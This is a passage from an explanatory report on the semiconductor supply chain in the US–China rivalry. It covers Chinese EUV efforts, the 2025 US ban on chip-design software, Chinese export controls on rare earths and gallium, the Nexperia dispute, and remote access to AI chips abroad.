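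These numbers weaken Dassen's argument in the short term. China was already trying to replace ASML's machines while it could still buy them, and a ban could not quickly end its shortage of precision parts. His argument is stronger in the long term, because a ban would give ASML's Chinese customers to domestic toolmakers. ChinaTalk is more concerned about this effect for etching and deposition machines, where Chinese products are already at or near the level that advanced chips require.

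### The search for a Chinese EUV machine

China is much further from making a working EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government's target for chips was 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. The prototype had still made no chips by August 2026, according to James.

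In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai company founded two years earlier, displayed a prototype of an EUV light source. Like ASML's light sources, it uses a laser to create plasma. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese. It lists a 1,000-watt laser, an output of more than 15 watts and over 100 hours of continuous operation, but EconoTimes could not confirm that the model on display had these specifications (*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026).

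ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018, as HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) points out. At the time, its machines could expose about 125 wafers an hour. All else being equal, a machine with a 15-watt source would expose seven or eight. Only about 0.3 watts would reach the wafer after the losses at each mirror.

Langdao says its source turns slightly more than 2% of the laser's energy into EUV light. At 2%, it would need a laser of at least 12,500 watts to produce 250 watts of EUV, and the rest of the equipment would have to withstand the extra heat and tin debris. The company is developing a more powerful model. Long-term stability is the other main obstacle, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). A hundred hours is about four days, but a chip factory needs its machines to run continuously for months.

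Langdao's staff expected mass production of the light source in three to five years. Even if they are right, China would still need mirrors like those from Zeiss and would have to combine all the parts into a reliable machine. Specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade.

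Ahn thought China might be publicising the prototype, which is far from ready for factory use, to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said that state-backed projects have to show results and can use such announcements to attract more funding.

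## Chip design software: the 2025 cut-off

In late May 2025 the United States stopped the three leading suppliers of chip design software, also called electronic design automation (EDA) software, from selling to China. It let them resume in early July. EDA software produces the patterns that lithography machines print. Nvidia's H200 has 80 billion transistors, and an engineer placing one per second by hand would need about 2,500 years to place them all.

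### From a written description to a layout

For a digital chip such as an AI processor, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers write code that describes how data should move through the chip at each tick of its clock. Simulation software checks that the described circuit does what they intended.
2. Logic synthesis software translates the description into gates, which are small circuits that perform operations such as AND and OR.
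3. Placement and routing software gives every gate a position and draws the wires between them.
4. Analysis software calculates how fast signals will travel through the finished layout and whether every part of the chip will get enough power.
5. Physical verification software checks the layout against the foundry's rules, such as the minimum distance between two wires. The result is a file from which a mask maker can produce photomasks.

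The calculations in step 4 have to be very accurate. A processor running at 2 gigahertz has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) between clock ticks. If a signal passes through 20 gates that take 20 picoseconds each, 100 picoseconds remain for the wires. If the wires take 120 picoseconds but the software calculates 100, it will approve a chip that fails at that speed.

To predict such delays, the software needs data from the foundry. Each foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files describing its transistors, wires and layout rules. Foundries base these files on measurements of their own test chips, so a kit for a TSMC process doesn't work for a Samsung one. Foundries also test design tools against their processes and certify the ones that give accurate results.

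Certification makes it hard for a new software company to win customers. The company needs a foundry's confidential data to tune its tools, but a foundry has little reason to spend engineers' time on tools that few customers use. Customers are also cautious, because a set of masks for an advanced chip can cost more than $10 million and a mistake can delay a product by months.

Most designers therefore use tools from Synopsys and Cadence, both based in California, or from Siemens EDA, an American business that the German company Siemens bought in 2017. TrendForce put their shares of the world market in 2024 at 31%, 30% and 13%. Xinhua reported in April 2025 that the three together had more than 70% of the Chinese market.

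### The 2022 control on gate-all-around software

In August 2022, the United States began requiring a licence to send China EDA software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, under BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). In these transistors, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel the current flows through, which reduces leakage. BIS considered these transistors key to making chips of the 3-nanometre generation and beyond.

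The control took effect on 14 October 2022 and covered tools for turning a circuit description into a layout and tools for optimising power or timing. BIS admitted that it could be hard to tell whether a program was "specially designed" for gate-all-around chips, and asked the industry which features to look for. EDA companies sell software in modules, many of which also work for older transistors.

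The rule had little immediate effect on Chinese factories, which could not make gate-all-around chips anyway. Huawei's 7-nanometre processors use an older type of transistor, as do TSMC's 3-nanometre chips. Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List could still buy the software to design both kinds of chip.

### The letters of May 2025

The 2025 restrictions were much broader. On 23 May, BIS told Cadence that it needed a licence to supply EDA software and technology classified under the export-control codes 3D991 and 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China, according to a Cadence filing quoted by TipRanks. The requirement also applied to Chinese military users elsewhere. BIS said there was an unacceptable risk that the software would be put to military use.

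Software with these codes had not normally needed a licence for China. BIS imposed the requirement by writing to individual companies, which let it act without publishing a rule. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) says three major EDA companies reportedly received letters.

Synopsys had just published its quarterly results, and its managers had told investors they had heard nothing from BIS. A letter from BIS arrived on 29 May, and the company withdrew its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). It told its staff in China to halt sales and services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip design software giant pauses China sales and suspends financial guidance*.

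China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's $6.1 billion revenue in its 2024 financial year, according to its annual report. Finviz's *Synopsys (SNPS) Halts Guidance After BIS China Export Notice* gives a lower share, roughly 12%. At those rates, Synopsys would normally have earned $70 million to $90 million in China during the 34 days it was under restrictions. Some of that revenue was probably only delayed. But in September 2025 Synopsys partly blamed disappointing sales of its ready-made circuit blocks on the restrictions, which had disrupted new chip projects in China.

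The United States imposed the ban because China was slow to approve rare-earth exports, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). American officials thought the delays violated the spirit of a trade truce reached in Geneva. Talks in London in June did not end the ban immediately, but BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July as the two countries began to carry out a deal. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reported that all three suppliers could again sell to China without the new licences.

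The official reason for the ban was military risk, but that risk had not changed in six weeks. The United States was using EDA software as a bargaining chip. President Trump did so again in October 2025, when he threatened export controls on "any and all critical software" after China announced new rare-earth rules. He dropped the threat after reaching another truce with Xi.

### What six weeks without supplies could show

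The six-week cut-off was too short to show whether Chinese companies could design advanced chips without American software. Ravi Subramanian, Synopsys's chief product management officer, said in 2026 that designers now had to finish a chip within a year, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026). Even on that schedule, the 40-day ban on Cadence would have covered only about a ninth of a project.

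Many customers could also keep working with software they already had. Designers usually run EDA tools on their own computers under licences that last several years, and an installed copy generally works until its licence expires. If licences last three years and expire at an even rate, under 4% would expire in 40 days, but a third would in a year.

An EDA ban therefore takes effect more slowly than most. In the economic model described earlier, a ban does the most damage at the start, before the target finds substitutes. With installed software, the damage grows for the first few years as licences expire, and falls only if good substitutes arrive. By contrast, a factory can use up its stock of rare-earth magnets within weeks. This difference put the United States under more pressure to settle quickly in 2025, although China had more to lose from a long ban.

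The ban disrupted existing customers to some extent. After it ended, Synopsys (2025) said it was working to restore access to restricted products, and Cadence said something similar in a filing quoted by TipRanks. Customers who lose support cannot get help with faults. They may also be unable to use a foundry's latest design kit, since a new kit can require a new version of the software.

Piracy could help some companies through a longer ban, since software is much easier to copy than processors are to smuggle. But a pirated copy comes without support or reliable updates, so it is more useful for an established manufacturing process than for a new one whose files change every few months. A company that sells chips abroad could also be sued for using pirated software.

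Buyers can also hide who they are. According to a BIS order, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent restricted items, including EDA hardware and software, 56 times between 2015 and 2020 to an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. Cadence agreed to pay a $95 million penalty, which BIS (2025) announced less than four weeks after lifting the ban.

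Huawei has been under American restrictions since 2019, so its experience is a better test of a cut-off than the 2025 ban. It has kept designing processors, including the 7-nanometre Ascends. In 2023 Huawei said that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for chips of the 14-nanometre generation and older. The Ascends are more advanced, so Huawei may also have relied on American software it obtained earlier. Few Chinese chip designers have enough engineers to copy its approach.

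### Which steps Chinese tools cover

Empyrean, China's largest EDA company, has complete sets of tools for analogue, memory, radio-frequency and display chips, according to 中财网's *华大九天Q3盈利暴增11倍 数字EDA全流程拐点将至* (2026). It is still assembling a complete set for digital chips, which include AI processors. One missing tool can stop a design, because a company without adequate placement and routing software cannot produce a layout to verify, even if its verification software is good.

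Empyrean has been filling the gaps by buying into other Chinese companies. Li (2026) reported in November, in *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*, that Empyrean planned to take control of Easy-Logic, which makes software for optimising digital logic. Empyrean has also invested in Xinxingji (芯行纪), a placement and routing company. Korean chip designers could benefit too, as the title of Li (2026), *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*, suggests.

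Empyrean is still far smaller than its American competitors. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 960 million yuan (about $144 million), up 19% from a year earlier. Cadence's revenue in a single quarter was 11 times as much. *华大九天(301269)：Q3营收增长提速 发布AI平台* (苏 and 刘, 2026) reports that Empyrean spent 66% of its revenue on research and development, but that came to only about $95 million.

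The 2025 ban gave Chinese designers a reason to buy domestic software, yet Empyrean's software sales grew by only 4.9% in the first half of 2026. Once American tools were available again, most customers probably saw little reason to switch in the middle of a project. 浦 and 陈 (2026) point out in *华大九天(301269)：26Q3业绩明显加速 数字全流程与AI产品布局日益完善* that most of the company's growth came from technical services. They think software did better in the third quarter, but the company's profit of 72 million yuan that quarter included 67 million yuan of "other income", mainly tax refunds and project subsidies.

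Huawei has worked on getting tools from several small companies to work together. In November 2026 it presented a chain of Chinese EDA tools that it had tested on a chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). One of the suppliers, Phlexing, makes software that works out the resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires, which engineers need for the timing calculations in step 4. Its chairman, He Qing, called the project the industry's first successful integration of a Chinese tool chain. This is progress, but a chain that works for a simple chip may not work for an AI processor.

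Chinese companies may have a better chance in software for three-dimensional chips. In May 2026 Huawei proposed stacking circuits vertically to improve performance without more advanced lithography machines. Cao (2026) reports in *Can Huawei's breakthrough help China's chip design software firms catch US rivals?* that within weeks Empyrean released Argus, a program for verifying such designs, and Peking University showed a prototype design tool. Xpeedic, a Shanghai EDA company, added a three-dimensional design kit in October. But Cadence already sells a platform for three-dimensional chips, and analysts told Cao that Chinese suppliers would still find it hard to catch up.

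American restrictions on manufacturing also affect the market for design software. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 covers processors, data centres and foundries, but not EDA tools. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the foundry changes give the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. A Chinese designer with the best American software may therefore be unable to have its chip made in Taiwan.

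The American hold on design software could weaken over time. Chinese designers who cannot use TSMC have to use SMIC or another domestic foundry, where TSMC's certification of American tools is worth much less. SMIC also has good reason to share its data with Chinese software companies, because its customers could lose their American tools at any time.

### AI agents and the older tools

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot reported that its Kimi K3 model had designed a prototype AI chip in 48 hours without human help. The model used only open-source EDA tools. Synopsys's shares fell by about 8% the next day and Cadence's by nearly as much, according to 宁 (2026), in *大模型涉足半导体设计，EDA会"颤抖"吗？*

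Investors had probably overreacted. Kimi K3 used a free 45-nanometre library, several generations behind current AI processors, and nobody manufactured the chip. Moonshot called it an early proof of concept. Open-source tools may be good enough for simple chips, but the files for advanced processes are confidential and foundries tune them for commercial software.

AI helped OpenAI and the American chip company Broadcom design a more advanced chip, the 3-nanometre Jalapeño processor. OpenAI's models reduced the area of one type of multiplier by 56% and sped up testing, but the final checks still used commercial EDA software. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) likewise found that the AI agents sold by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens depend on the companies' older tools. An agent can propose thousands of layouts, but it needs accurate software to find out which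 will work.

Chinese EDA companies are taking the same approach. Empyrean has built an AI platform on Chinese open-source models and checks the results with its own verification software. Empyrean says agents have cut one design task from four weeks to one (PurePC, *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI*, 2026). In August, local authorities in Beijing announced a plan to use AI throughout chip design and production (Li, *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging*, 2026).

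AI could also weaken the incumbents by helping Chinese companies write EDA software faster. But those companies would still need foundry measurements to tune the software and customers willing to risk designing a chip with it. Teng Jinqing, a Cadence executive, argues that even powerful AI cannot make up for weak underlying tools. Cadence has an interest in saying so, but the Jalapeño project supports the claim.

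On 30 September Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model for automating chip design. Subramanian then said the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to make similar tools for the Chinese market. If the American government allows this, Chinese designers will have less reason to switch to Empyrean, but they will also be able to develop competitors to Nvidia's chips faster.

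## Rare earths, gallium and other Chinese export controls

The United States lifted its 2025 ban on chip design software in return for faster Chinese approval of rare-earth exports. Rare earths are 17 metals, including neodymium, dysprosium and yttrium, that manufacturers need for strong magnets, heat-resistant coatings and other products. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China is also the largest producer of gallium and germanium, which are used in electronics and optics. As of early December 2026, China had suspended its broadest controls on these materials until January, but exporters still needed licences for many of the materials.

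### Why refining is the scarce step

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, and several countries mine them. China produced 270,000 tonnes in 2025, while the United States, Australia and Myanmar together produced 102,000 tonnes, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top 10 countries by rare earth elements production*. Refining is far more concentrated than mining. *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy CRU that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, a group that includes dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. Ore from Myanmar usually goes to China for separation.

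Rare earths are hard to separate because they occur together in the same ore and react in nearly the same way. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an oily solvent that absorbs one metal slightly more readily than another. It lets the two liquids settle, then repeats the process in the next tank.

If each tank raises the ratio of the wanted metal to an unwanted one by 50%, a refinery starting from equal amounts needs 29 tanks to reach 100,000 parts to one (1.5 to the 29th power is about 128,000). Ore contains a dozen or more rare earths, so real plants have hundreds of tanks. These plants also produce acid waste that is often slightly radioactive.

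Gallium and germanium are both by-products. Gallium comes from refining bauxite for aluminium, and most germanium comes from zinc refineries or coal ash. China produced up to 98% of the world's gallium in 2023, according to the US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). Refineries elsewhere could also extract gallium, but few did while Chinese gallium was cheap.

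Trade statistics can hide this dependence. The United States buys rare-earth compounds and metals from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia, but USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that these imports were made from raw materials produced in Australia, China and elsewhere.

### Where AI depends on these materials

An AI processor is mostly silicon, but the machines that make it need several Chinese materials. Lithography machines move wafers with motors that contain neodymium magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium helps such magnets withstand heat. Etching machines carve wafers with an electrically charged gas that also wears away the machine's interior, releasing particles that can ruin chips. Manufacturers protect the interior parts with coatings that contain yttrium.

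Germanium lenses focus the carbon dioxide lasers that cut wafers, drill circuit boards and power EUV light sources. According to an industry source cited in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실* (권, 2026), a Japanese supplier of these optics had about a year's stock of germanium at the start of 2026 and almost none by December. Delivery times for customers have grown from a year at most to three or four years. 권's account covers Korean makers of laser equipment, not ASML's supplier, Trumpf.

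Chipmakers also use a tungsten gas, WF₆, to deposit the metal that connects transistors to their wiring. China has required licences to export tungsten since February 2025. By June 2026 the price of the gas had reportedly risen by more than 200% (Read, 2026, *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens*).

Data centres need some of the same materials. Hard disks and cooling fans contain rare-earth magnets, and the lasers that send data through optical fibre often contain gallium. Gallium nitride chips can make power supplies smaller and more efficient. Operators can reduce this dependence by storing data on flash drives, which have no magnets, or by using silicon power chips.

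Cars need far more of these materials than AI does. If an electric car contains 1.5 kilograms of magnets, 20 million cars need 30,000 tonnes. If a lithography machine contained 100 kilograms and ASML sold 400 machines a year, those machines would need only 40 tonnes. Fighter jets and missiles also need rare-earth magnets, which is why the Pentagon pays for much of the American effort to replace Chinese supplies.

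The AI supply chain uses so little yttrium that it can absorb enormous price increases. Two kilograms of yttrium oxide would have cost about $2,300 in Europe in November 2026, a trivial amount for an etching machine that sells for millions. The greater danger is that no yttrium will be available at any price once stocks run out.

### From the 2010 dispute to the licences of 2025

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then stopped for about two months, although the Chinese government denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain within three weeks. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) reports that rare-earth prices rose tenfold by some estimates.

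The United States, Japan and the European Union challenged China's export quotas at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014. China abolished the quotas the next year. It justifies its current controls on national security grounds, which makes them harder to challenge.

China began restricting metals for the chip industry in August 2023, after the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to limit sales of chipmaking machines. These are its main controls since then:

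| Date | Materials | Restriction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium, germanium | Licence for all destinations | In force |
| September 2024 | Antimony | Licence for all destinations | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials | Ban on exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | All dual-use items | Ban on exports to American military users | In force |
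| February 2025 | Tungsten, molybdenum, indium, bismuth, tellurium | Licence for all destinations | In force |
| April 2025 | Samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium, yttrium | Licence for all destinations | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths; some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Licence | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China announced the December 2024 ban one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. It also told companies in other countries not to pass the materials on to American buyers, but this was hard to enforce. Reuters reported in 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico.

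The licensing rules that China introduced in April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, did more damage. Exporters had to wait while officials checked who would use each shipment, and magnets soon ran short. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May, and Suzuki stopped making one of its small cars in Japan. The controls applied to every country, so they also hurt companies in Europe and Japan, though the dispute was mainly between China and the United States.

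American and Chinese officials had agreed in Geneva that month to cut the tariffs on each other's goods, which had risen above 100%. Under the later deal that ended the American software ban, China approved more licences but kept the licensing system.

### The 0.1% rule

China greatly expanded its export controls on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. It added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the seven rare earths it already controlled. That left only four without controls, apart from promethium, which barely exists in nature. China also claimed authority over some goods that foreign companies make outside China.

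MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to export a listed item if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. The list covers some types of magnet, parts that contain them, and sputtering targets, which are blocks of metal that chipmaking machines bombard to coat wafers with a thin film.

Suppose a German company sells a $20,000 motor for moving wafers. The motor contains two kilograms of neodymium magnets, of which 3%, or 60 grams, is Chinese dysprosium. The neodymium does not count because the notice does not list it. At $500 a kilogram, the dysprosium is worth $30, or 0.15% of the motor's price, so the company needs a licence to ship the motor even to the Netherlands.

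If dysprosium costs $250 a kilogram, the share is 0.075% and the company needs no licence. The notice gives no method for valuing the metal, which matters because dysprosium cost about 20 times as much abroad as in China in November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that 王 cites.

The rule would affect spare parts more than complete machines. A $10 million machine with 100 such motors would contain $3,000 worth of Chinese dysprosium, or 0.03% of the machine's value, so it would pass the test. But its manufacturer would need a licence to send a customer one replacement motor.

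The 0.1% test is a much stricter version of the American de minimis rule. A separate clause, closer to the foreign direct product rule, would cover listed magnets and targets that foreign companies make with Chinese rare-earth technology, as Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) explains.

The American rule still covers more of the AI supply chain, because it can apply to a processor made with American machines. The Chinese rule has no equivalent provision, and a processor contains no magnets, so it would not normally need a Chinese licence.

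The rule would affect chipmakers mainly through their suppliers. MOFCOM said it would review applications case by case if the items were for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. It would do the same for AI research with potential military uses. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese policy, points out that these descriptions are almost identical to those in American controls. Applicants would also have to tell China what they were making and for whom, which would give it the kind of information BIS gets through its own licensing.

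### Nexperia

Another dispute that autumn showed that China could also pressure Europe through simple chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes and transistors that often cost only a few cents each. It sends most of the chips it makes in Europe to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's technology and production would move to China. A court suspended the Chinese chief executive. American officials had warned the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia might have to replace him to avoid the restrictions on its owner, Wingtech, which was on the US Entity List.

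China responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers use Nexperia's chips in everything from lights to brakes, and they usually need months to test a replacement. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico within weeks. In terms of the economic model above, the chips made up a tiny share of a car's cost but had almost no short-term substitutes.

China began allowing some exports again in November, after Trump and Xi met. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. But the company remained divided because its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. In February 2026, an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into its management.

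Nexperia's chips have little to do with AI, and foreign companies can package them outside China given time to build the capacity. The Dutch government had thought mainly about keeping technology in Europe, but China found a weakness in packaging, a much less advanced step in the company's production. The Netherlands would have to consider such weaknesses again if the MATCH Act forced ASML to stop servicing machines in China.

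### The truce and its extensions

The October rules led Trump to threaten an additional 100% tariff. He and Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended its new rule on subsidiaries for a year. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 and the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November.

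The White House also said that China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals to American users and their suppliers, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A general licence lets an exporter make many shipments without applying for each one. But trade did not return to normal. 王 reports that China sent the United States about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026 and none in May or June. Some Chinese suppliers were reluctant to ship even with a licence, because they feared a customer might resell the material to a prohibited user.

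*China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 without reaching a lasting agreement. On 9 November China extended the suspension of the October controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027. *国务院关税税则委员会发布公告调整对原产于美国的进口商品加征关税措施* (新华网, 2026) reports a matching extension for tariffs, with China keeping a 10% tariff on American goods and continuing to suspend another 24%.

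On 24 November China also extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, this time to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, stressed that the general licensing requirements and the ban on exports to American military users remained, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20% on Chinese goods. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

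The short extension gives China another chance to demand concessions in January. It may also suit the United States, which gets a few more weeks to build up stocks. But American companies cannot plan a new factory around a two-month extension, so they have little reason to stop looking for other suppliers.

### Japan's yttrium shortage

The truce did not cover Japan. In January 2026, China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan after the Japanese prime minister suggested that Japan might intervene militarily in a conflict over Taiwan.

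Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026, according to 王. Japan's total imports fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes, even though the figures imply that it roughly tripled its purchases from other countries, from about 90 tonnes to 276. In September Japan was paying 64 times as much per kilogram as a year earlier.

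In October, Japanese officials and traders warned that shortages could disrupt production of cars, weapons and chips within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Japan's industry minister denied that supplies were about to run out. Kioxia, a large maker of flash memory, said in November that the shortage had not affected its production.

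Smaller suppliers were already short of yttrium. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese metals company, had planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into protective coatings for chipmaking machines and sell these to Chinese customers. By August it had none to spare for China. Two North American coating companies had stopped part of their production in February because they could not get enough yttrium. Chip factories can hold out longer because they and their main suppliers keep stocks, but those stocks will not last indefinitely.

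### How long new refineries take

Camba argues that China's threats to restrict rare earths become weaker each time it carries them out, because prices rise and governments subsidise new suppliers. He thinks American chip controls will last longer because chips keep improving, which makes it harder for the targeted country to catch up. He expects refineries planned in Australia, Canada, Norway and elsewhere to reduce China's advantage substantially if they reach their planned capacity by the early 2030s.

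Japan's experience only partly supports him. After the 2010 dispute, Japan invested in Lynas, an Australian company with a refinery in Malaysia, and reduced its dependence on China. But the trading company Sojitz, which began working with Lynas in 2011, did not import dysprosium and terbium from the refinery until October 2025. 王 reports that Sojitz expects more heavy rare earths, including yttrium, in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, while Lynas plans to produce yttrium in 2028.

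Other projects are on a similar schedule. France's Solvay already knows how to separate rare earths, but a new Brazilian supplier will not start shipping raw material to it until 2028. In Japan, Shin-Etsu plans to spend at least 35 billion yen on a refinery for 16 rare earths, including yttrium (吳, 2026, *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*). USA Rare Earth has moved faster. It delivered its first yttrium oxide to a customer in November 2026, but from a demonstration plant in Colorado.

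Price risk adds to the delays caused by chemistry. A refinery takes years to build, and China can lower prices at any time by approving more exports. In November yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). A refinery that could produce it for $50 would be very profitable at the North American price but would go bankrupt if the price fell to the Chinese level. Investors remember Molycorp, the American company that expanded its California mine after the 2010 price increase and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed.

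Governments can remove some of this risk by guaranteeing a minimum price. The Pentagon has promised MP Materials, which now owns the California mine, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. MP received $8.1 million from the guarantee in the third quarter of 2026. But both metals are among the four whose export China has not restricted, so the guarantee helps the general supply of magnets more than it eases the current shortage of yttrium and dysprosium.

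Camba also argues that a rare-earth ban hurts China's own manufacturers by raising domestic prices, citing a 40% increase in the Chinese price of neodymium and praseodymium in August 2025. In 2026, however, Chinese buyers paid less than 1% of the foreign price for yttrium. Such a gap would be expected when exporters have to sell at home instead, and it gives Chinese makers of coatings and magnets an advantage over foreign competitors.

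AI companies may escape this chokepoint sooner than carmakers because they and their suppliers need only small amounts of rare earths. Even a small refinery could supply the yttrium for chipmaking machines, and toolmakers could outbid almost any other buyer for it. If Lynas keeps to its schedule, the most dangerous period for chip production will be the next year or two, while factories run down their stocks. Carmakers will probably depend on Chinese refineries into the 2030s, so China will still be able to pressure Washington over chips after chipmakers have found other suppliers.

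## Rented computing power and data centres abroad

Chinese AI developers can use American processors without importing them. Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed an American licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips but could usually rent thousands of them in another country without a licence. American export law controlled where a chip went and who received it, but not who used it over the internet. A developer in Beijing could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result.

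On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule to close most of this gap. By then, authorities in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, had illegally diverted some of them.

### How much a customer could rent

BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip does not move, and the customer receives only the results. The main exception was for military uses. In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence.

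Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A large training run might achieve 40% of that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The total is:

10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in 2025, uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the rented chips could have trained it ten times. They would not have been enough for the largest American models of that year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 16 times as many as the rental would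 provide.

Chinese companies have trained models on rented servers abroad. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their luggage, because sending that much data over the internet would have taken months. Their company had rented about 300 servers there, which would contain about 2,400 chips if each server had eight.

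Renting abroad also let Chinese companies avoid their government's limits on importing H200s and use newer Nvidia chips that the United States does not license for sale to China. By mid-November 2026, Chinese AI firms were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad, according to a Reuters report mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026).

### The AI Diffusion rule

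The Biden administration tried to limit chip exports to the countries where such data centres were growing. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export advanced AI processors to any country. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited press reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. BIS wanted developers to build the largest clusters of chips in places where theft and diversion were less likely.

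The rule divided the world into three groups:

- **Close allies.** Companies from 18 countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import chips largely freely.
- **Most other countries.** Each could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 790 million by the end of 2027, equal to some 50,000 H100s. Data centre operators that met American security standards could get more, and small orders did not count towards the limit.
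- **Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau.** BIS would refuse nearly all applications for this group, which included China and Russia.

Malaysia, Singapore and 17 of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group. The European Commission said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

American cloud companies objected too. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, called the rule one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries in the middle group would turn to China if they could not rely on American supplies.

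China had few AI chips to offer them at the time, because Huawei could not make enough even for Chinese customers. But Smith's argument was about the longer term, and a country planning data centres for the next decade would not want to depend on a quota that Washington could change.

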